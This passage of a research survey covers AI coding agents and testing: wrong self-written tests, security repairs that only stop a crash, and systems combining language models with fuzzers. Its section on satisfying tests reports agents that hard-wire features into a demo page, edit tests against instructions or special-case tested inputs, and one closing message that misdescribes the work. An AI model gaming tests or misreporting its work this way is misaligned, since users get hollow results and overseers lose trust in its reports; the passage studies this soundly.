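All four models improved with correct tests and got worse with tests they wrote themselves. Most of the individual tests they wrote were right. GPT-4o's expected answers were correct about 90% of the time, but only 59% of its ten-test sets were free of mistakes. That is more than the roughly one third that would be expected if the mistakes were independent, because they were concentrated in some problems.

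How much harm wrong tests do depends on how good the first program is. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's first program was right for about 92 of every 100 problems. If the 41% of test sets with a mistake were spread evenly, about 38 correct programs would fail a wrong test, while at most 8 wrong programs could fail a right one. Most failures would then be false alarms, and Chen, Tao and colleagues found that on easy problems, failing tests rejected correct programs more often than wrong ones. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's first program was right only 46.0% of the time, so more of the failures were real, and revision raised its score to 48.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score still fell, from 55.8% to 49.3%.

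Wrong feedback did more harm when it was more detailed. On HumanEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell 1.2 points when the model was told only that its program had failed, and 7.3 points when it was also given the test's expected answer. The test inputs were much more reliable than the expected answers, and 95% to 98% of the inputs were valid on HumanEval. The researchers therefore tried showing each model the values its program computed on those inputs, without the expected answer or whether the program had passed. This mostly gave small gains. For example, GPT-4o rose from 76.5% to 79.1% on MBPP+, though Llama 3 70B got slightly worse on the same problems.

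Correct tests are harder to write for a real project than for a short function. *REAgent* (2026) counts a model's tests as correct if they reproduce the reported bug and pass after the developers' repair, and if the tests of existing behaviour pass throughout. Only 13% were correct when a model wrote them directly. With the paper's own method, the average share ranged from 23% to 46% and rose with more iterations. The agents still repaired more bugs with these imperfect tests. A wrong test is evidently less harmful when the agent treats it as a clue and can check it against the bug report.

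### Satisfying the tests instead of the request

Correct tests can also mislead an agent if they cover only part of what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues asked GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table for web pages in a different programming framework, as a reusable library that other programs could call. The 222 tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. They ran on a demonstration page that used the library, because they needed a displayed table to click on.

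In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones passed, but could not see the tests' code. Eleven of these runs ended with 221 or 222 passes. In the remaining run, the agent never used the tests, and its library passed 161.

Despite the near-perfect scores, in 7 of the 12 runs the agent had written features such as sorting and row selection directly into the demonstration page, and the matching parts of the library were unused or missing. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced the library's code for resizing columns with code that does nothing. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one of the seven runs, while 12 of them failed in a run where the page used the library. One agent delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library,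 though its closing message described standalone components.

A faithful library would have passed every test, so the tests did not conflict with the request. But they could not detect which file contained the behaviour, and the agents ignored that part of the request. GPT-5.5 did this in five of its six runs with the tests, and Opus 4.7 in two of six. Opus did so only when the prompt omitted the statement that the tests were a development aid and not the goal. The experiment covered one task and 18 runs, so it can't show how common the failure is elsewhere.

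In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written request, for instance by changing one expected answer. They told agents to follow the request and leave the tests alone. An agent that obeyed would always fail, so every pass was a violation. GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer. Agents passed by editing the tests despite the instruction, or by writing code that recognised the tested case and returned the altered answer. On competitive programming problems with one altered answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

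When agents could submit several times and learn which tests had failed, their average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on impossible ones. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero but also reduced success on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only kept success on ordinary tasks intact and prevented agents from editing the tests, though they could still write code to fit them. Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop and ask for a person when a task seemed flawed. GPT-5's pass rate on tasks with contradictory tests then fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

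### Security repairs that only stop the crash

Repairing a security fault usually starts from a better oracle, because there is already an input that reproduces the fault and a sanitiser report. The simplest test of a repair is to run that input again. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a repair "plausible" if the program compiles, the fault no longer appears and the project's tests pass. A plausible repair can still be wrong, for example if it removes an important function instead of correcting it.

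Two repairs to `days_for` could both make it return −1 for the reproducing input 202413013 and still be wrong. One rejects the date if `month > 12`, which lets month 00 through. The other rejects it if `month < 1 || month >= 12`, which prevents every bad read but also rejects December. A tester needs a different crashing input to expose the first mistake and an ordinary December date to expose the second.

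Agents often make this kind of mistake. On the 300 repair tasks that Shen and colleagues took from SEC-bench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.3%. In 92 of those tasks, the developers had made their repair outside the functions in the sanitiser's chain of calls, but 64% of the agent's repairs changed a function on that chain. In one fault in mruby, a version of the Ruby language, the compiler mishandled calls with many arguments, which caused the component that runs the compiled code to read out of bounds. The developers corrected the compiler, while the agent added a check where the crash occurred. The check stopped the reported error, but the compiler still produced wrong code, so a related operation could still read out of bounds and other calls could silently give wrong results.

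Meta (2025) released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark that tests more than whether a repair stops the original crash. It also fuzzes the repaired program and compares its behaviour with that of a correct version (differential testing). Meta's software reports the share of repairs that pass fuzzing separately from the share that count as correct. Shen and colleagues argue that both checks have weaknesses. General fuzzing rarely finds another input that triggers the same fault because it spreads across the whole program. The differential test compares values inside individual functions, so it may reject a good repair that reaches the same result in another way.

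PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 projects. Each task puts an old fault into a newer version of the code, with the surrounding lines rewritten so that a remembered repair would no longer fit. A fuzzer that starts from the input that originally reproduced the fault, and stays close to its execution path, produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per fault. A second, general fuzzer added a median of 4. The repaired program must run on all of these inputs without crashing, give the same output as a correct repair on harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests.

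The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Agent | Stopped the original crash (%) | Stopped every crashing input (%) | Passed all checks (%) | Crash-stopping repairs that failed another check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 | 39 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 58.2 | 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 | 42 |
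| Atlantis, from a US government competition | 92.0 | 70.9 | 48.4 | 47 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 56 |

Among the best three agents, about two in five repairs that stopped the crash failed a deeper check. Across all 11 agents in the study, checking only whether the original crash stopped inflated the score by a factor of 1.83 on average. Every agent could run the input that reproduced the crash, so it could keep working until the crash disappeared, and the task included no instruction to look further. A bigger budget hardly helped, and 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent.

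These failure rates are probably higher than those for security faults in general, because Shen and colleagues kept only faults whose true repair lies outside the sanitiser's call stack. Their output comparison may also reject a few valid repairs that handle an unusual input differently from the reference. However, each fuzzer ran for only ten minutes, so some bad repairs may have passed.

Other studies also find large gaps. *P2Patch* (2026) searches for a way around each repair that has passed its checks. Across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the search succeeded in 41% of runs. Shen and colleagues cite a study of the competition that Atlantis entered, which found that 16% to 38% of the repairs by that team's system and Claude Code were wrong although they had passed every automatic check. *ExploreRepair* (2026) reports an "overfitting rate", the share of all tasks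 in which a repair blocks the reproducing input but fails the project's tests. Calculated the same way, Codex's rate on PatchBench would be 38%, though PatchBench's checks go beyond the project's tests.

Adding automatic checks catches more of these mistakes, but passing them all doesn't prove that a repair is correct. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that two repairs can both pass a rerun of the reproducing input, the developers' tests and fuzzing, while only one removes the cause. An expert who reconstructs the cause can usually tell them apart, but this takes too long for a large backlog. Google now offers automated repairs to open-source C and C++ projects. It checks that the repaired program compiles, that the crash is gone and that the project's tests still pass. During the trial phase, its engineers also read every proposed repair before the maintainers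 see it.

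## Language models and fuzzers in one system

Shen and colleagues used fuzzers to produce the many crashing inputs they needed to check the agents' repairs. A fuzzer may run a small program thousands of times a second, while a model can take minutes to write one input. However, the model can use the program's code when writing that input, whereas the fuzzer has no information about what input the program expects.

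Random changes almost never pass the checksum in a PNG file, but a model that has read the code can work out the rule behind it, as it can for the simpler check digit in `days_for`. The model also doesn't have to write every input itself, because it can write a program that produces them:

```python
import random

def make_date():
    digits = [random.randrange(10) for _ in range(8)]
    digits.append(sum(digits) % 10)
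    return "".join(str(d) for d in digits)
```

Every date from this generator passes the check-digit test, and on average 88 in 100 have an invalid month. The model works out the rule once, and the computer can then apply it as often as the fuzzer needs.

### Generators that also feed a fuzzer

Seven teams built systems that combine language models and fuzzers for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the competition that supplied the Little CMS fault. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. The systems had to find and repair faults in open-source C and Java programs without human help.

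In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code of all seven finalists. Six teams had a model write Python scripts that produce starting inputs for their fuzzers. Five teams also had a model write inputs aimed directly at a fault, and passed these to their fuzzers even when they failed. A failed input can still help a fuzzer because it may have the right format and be wrong in only a few bytes. Three of the five also passed inputs from the fuzzer to the model. Other systems divide the work differently. In Locus, the model adds conditions to the program and the fuzzer does all the searching. Agents in SWE-Test's Online Arena start from inputs that a fuzzer has already collected.

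Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built Atlantis, the winning system. The team's *MLLA* describes the part of Atlantis that relies most on language models. In that part, agents read the harness, map which functions call one another, and judge which suspicious places could contain a real fault. Another agent then writes input generators for those places.

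The generator has its own execution feedback loop. In *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the scaffold runs the program on about 20 of the generator's outputs and merges their coverage. The model then revises the generator, for up to four rounds. Using several outputs helps because the generator's choices are partly random. A run on one output can stop early by chance, but if none of the 20 reaches a line, the generator probably breaks one of the program's rules.

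Merged coverage can also hide a weakness in a generator. If the model's generator ignored the check digit in `days_for` and drew all nine digits at random, each date would have a one in ten chance of passing, and at least one of 20 would pass 88% of the time. A merged record that listed only the lines reached would then usually look the same as the record for the correct generator.

The outputs also go to a fuzzer, which alters them and runs the program on the results. Team Atlanta gives the example of 3DXML, a format for design files that packs XML documents into a ZIP archive. A random change usually damages the archive, so the program rejects the file before it reads any XML. A generator can build a valid archive every time and vary only the contents.

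Atlantis also runs three general-purpose fuzzers in parallel on C programs, because each does well on different kinds of code. One component collects useful inputs from each fuzzer and shares them with the others. Another reruns every crashing input in a copy of the organisers' environment before submitting it. If the task concerns a recent change to the program, this component also checks that the input does not crash the version before the change.

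It is hard to tell how much the model contributed. Atlantis generated 1,003 crashing inputs in the final, and 118 passed the organisers' check. Of those, 84 came from the module that contains MLLA, but that module has six ways of producing inputs, ranging from an ordinary fuzzer to MLLA. Team Atlanta had turned off detailed logging to save money, so it could confirm from the organisers' logs only that MLLA contributed to at least seven vulnerabilities.

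### What the finalists found and spent

The organisers planted 63 faults in the final. They wrote most of them by hand, modelled on old ones, so that a model could not rely on memorised answers. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The finalists also found 18 faults that nobody had planted, six in C programs and twelve in Java. DARPA first announced 70 planted faults and later corrected the number, so older documents give lower percentages.

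DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports a total cost of $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, and a cost of about $152 per success. DARPA counts an accepted input, a repair, a judgement on someone else's fault report and a correct grouping of these as separate successes. At $152 each, the total would pay for about 2,360 successes, but there were only 54 planted faults. The total comes to about $6,600 per planted fault, although seven teams were searching for the same ones. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400, including repairs, for each planted fault it found.

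The table uses Kim and colleagues' figures for each team, with the corrected total of 63.

| Team | Planted faults found (of 63) | Spent on computing | Spent on models | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | $73,900 | $29,400 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | $18,500 | $21,100 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | $20,300 | $11,500 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 28 | $63,200 | $12,200 | 153.7 |
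| Shellphish | 28 | $54,900 | $2,900 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | $38,700 | $1,100 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | $7,100 | $700 | 9.6 |

42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many faults as the winner, Team Atlanta, and spent less than a twentieth as much on models. Zhang and colleagues describe its system as built around conventional fuzzing and program analysis, with models in minor roles such as writing starting inputs. The team came sixth mainly because an input that reproduced a fault earned at most two points, while a repair earned up to six. It earned 14 points for repairs, compared with Team Atlanta's 171.

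This doesn't mean that a model adds little to a fuzzer. 42-b3yond-6ug used a model to write starting inputs, and the competition suited fuzzers because the organisers supplied a harness for every scored task and counted only faults that a harness could reach. Lacrosse also relied mainly on fuzzing but found only one fault, so engineering quality evidently mattered too.

The finalists differed in their models, fuzzers, budgets and engineering, and their scores reflect all of these together. No team also entered a version of its system in which the model didn't see the results of its runs, so the scores can't be used to determine how much a model gained from that feedback.

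### Adding agents to a fuzzer in a controlled test

After the competition, Team Atlanta separately tested Gondar, a part of Atlantis that combines language-model agents with Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports results on 54 Java vulnerabilities: 20 from the competition, 19 published ones, and 15 that the team planted.

With three processor cores and 12 hours per target, Jazzer alone triggered the fault in 8 of the 54 cases. With 50 cores and 24 hours, about 33 times as much computing, it again triggered 8. It reached the vulnerable call in 21 other cases without triggering the fault, and it never reached the call in the remaining 25. On half the targets, Jazzer took no more than 15 minutes to cover 95% of the code it would cover in total.

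Gondar starts from a list of calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run system commands, and uses conventional analysis and a model to discard the harmless ones. One agent then writes inputs intended to reach each remaining call. Another starts from the inputs that reached a call and tries to trigger a fault there. The fuzzer Jazzer runs at the same time and receives every input the agents write, including those that fail.

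| System | Vulnerabilities triggered (of 54) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 |
| Gondar with GLM-5, an open-weight model | 35 | $392 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | between about $2,400 and $3,100 |

When Team Atlanta removed the agent that triggers faults, the system found 18 vulnerabilities instead of 37. That was still more than twice as many as the fuzzer Jazzer found alone, so better starting inputs helped even without that agent. Seven vulnerabilities could be triggered only by the agents and Jazzer together. In one case, in Apache ZooKeeper, the agent's file was nearly right and Jazzer completed it with small changes.

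Gondar's advantage would probably be smaller on other programs. Team Atlanta chose the benchmark, and more than a third of it came from the competition for which the team designed Gondar. All 54 vulnerabilities are also in Java, where triggering a fault often takes a particular kind of well-formed file. The competition's planted faults were mostly in C, and the success of 42-b3yond-6ug suggests that fuzzers can find many of those. The experiment removed whole agents rather than only withholding the results of their runs, so it measures the value of combining the tools more directly than the value of the feedback loop.

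### A model that prepares and supervises the fuzzing

Someone has to read a library's documentation and write a harness before a fuzzer can run, then sort the crashes afterwards. Google began giving some of this work to models early. Google (2024) reported that model-written harnesses had found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested heavily. For some of these vulnerabilities, the older harnesses had run the faulty lines without exposing the bug, as the harmless dates do in `days_for`.

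CERT Polska, the Polish team that responds to computer security incidents, is building fuzzlab, a system that automates most of the fuzzing process. The team's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes it as a proof of concept. Ordinary Python code decides when to call the language model and when to end a campaign, and the model carries out specific tasks within those rules.

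Conventional machine-learning models first rank a project's functions by how likely they are to contain a fault. The language model then writes harnesses for the riskiest ones. Fuzzlab compiles each harness and runs it under a fuzzer. If the build fails, or the harness stops reaching new code in the first 30% of its planned time, the language model receives the build errors or the coverage record and writes a new version. This loop revises the harness, so a good result means only that the fuzzer can now test the function effectively.

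A campaign normally has ten cycles, and harnesses that keep reaching new code get more time in the next cycle. The model writes structured inputs only in late cycles, after random changes stop producing results. This order saves money because the fuzzer finds the easy faults before the model searches for the hard ones. The model also monitors the whole process for problems, such as a sudden drop in coverage, and either fixes them or proposes a change to the procedure.

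In 21 days in April and May 2026, fuzzlab tested 50 open-source projects and recorded more than 100,000 crashes. After it merged crashes with matching error traces, 696 remained. The system classified 550 of them as real and 141 as false alarms, which leaves five unexplained. A typical false alarm is a crash that the harness itself causes, like the one from the three-byte array in `days_for`.

The language model makes this judgement, and CERT Polska doesn't report how many of the 550 have been confirmed by maintainers. The opposite mistake, marking a real fault as unreachable, would be harder to notice. Every later step that uses the model skips crashes with that mark, so the fault could stay in the database unreported. CERT Polska also gives no figures for the same projects without the model. The pilot campaigns did find real vulnerabilities, including one in Oracle's VirtualBox and one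 in ModSecurity, a firewall for web servers.

### BigSleep and Fuzzilli on the same code

Google runs a fuzzer and a language-model agent on the same code every day, so it can compare them directly. The agent, BigSleep, is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities. It grew out of Naptime, a 2024 framework for testing how well models find vulnerabilities. Google Project Zero (2024) announced BigSleep's first real find, a memory error in SQLite that the developers fixed the day they received the report. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers could not find the same error by traditional fuzzing.

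*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares BigSleep with Fuzzilli on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a strong baseline because Project Zero built it specifically for JavaScript engines. It continuously generates and runs JavaScript programs on many machines, and usually starts testing new V8 code within a few hours. BigSleep reviews the latest V8 changes once a day and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their reports through ClusterFuzz, Google's system for sorting crashes. Groß counted reports from April to September 2026, because BigSleep's automatic reviews began in April.

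| Reports counted | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Only those filed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Only vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates or intended behaviour | 45 | 37 |

BigSleep loses most of its reports at the first step. In its early months, it found many configuration and integration problems, such as a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings that did not yet work properly. These were real mistakes but had little effect on security. A fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs and checks for crashes would probably miss most of them, since a badly configured program can run without crashing. Fuzzing also did badly in Anthropic's test of logic bugs.

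Fuzzilli loses most of its vulnerability reports at the second step, largely because a fuzzer can trigger the same bug in many ways. ClusterFuzz recognises duplicates by comparing the chains of function calls in two crashes, so it can miss duplicates whose chains differ slightly. It once filed a Fuzzilli report on 11 May and closed it the same day because the test case no longer crashed V8. Groß thinks the report was probably a duplicate of a bug that a developer had just fixed.

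Such a report can look like a fixed bug even though no developer ever worked on it. Groß therefore counted a report only if at least one code change cited it as the reason for a fix. About one in five of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports met this criterion, compared with nearly half of BigSleep's.

Groß calls the final result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for BigSleep. If the two tools were equally likely to find each vulnerability, a gap of eight or more would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

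### How much the two tools overlap

In the bug tracker, the specific bugs that BigSleep and Fuzzilli found overlapped by 25%. If that figure is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities, both tools found about 16, BigSleep alone found about 29, and Fuzzilli alone found about 21.

Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that if Fuzzilli finds a bug within hours and a developer fixes it, BigSleep can't find that bug the next day, even if it otherwise would have. Groß therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to test whether one tool could find what the other had found, and estimated the overlap at roughly 60%. That estimate could be too high if the model had memorized some of the older vulnerabilities from its training data.

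With either figure, a large share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one tool, and Groß recommends using both. But a low overlap doesn't by itself prove that models and fuzzers find different kinds of fault, because two similar tools will also find few of the same faults if there are many faults and each tool finds only some of them.

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security vendor Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects, with the same instructions and checks. Echo removed duplicates and false alarms from the models' 446 findings, leaving 121 distinct potential issues. Only one of these appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two models' results, and the other 100 appeared in just one model's results. Part of the gain from adding a fuzzer to BigSleep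 may therefore come from having a second searcher of any kind. Running BigSleep twice on the same changes would show how much.

Groß does not compare the cost of the two tools. Google has put some work into making ClusterFuzz cheaper to run but has not done the same for BigSleep, and it has not tuned either system for the lowest cost per bug. A comparison of current costs would mostly reflect that difference in effort.

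The comparison also doesn't include a version of BigSleep that works without feedback. The 45 vulnerabilities depend on its model, its instructions, the code changes it receives and whatever it learns from running its test cases. To isolate the effect of this feedback, Google would have to give BigSleep the same changes twice and withhold the test results the second time, as Shi and colleagues did with the verifier in SWE-Test.
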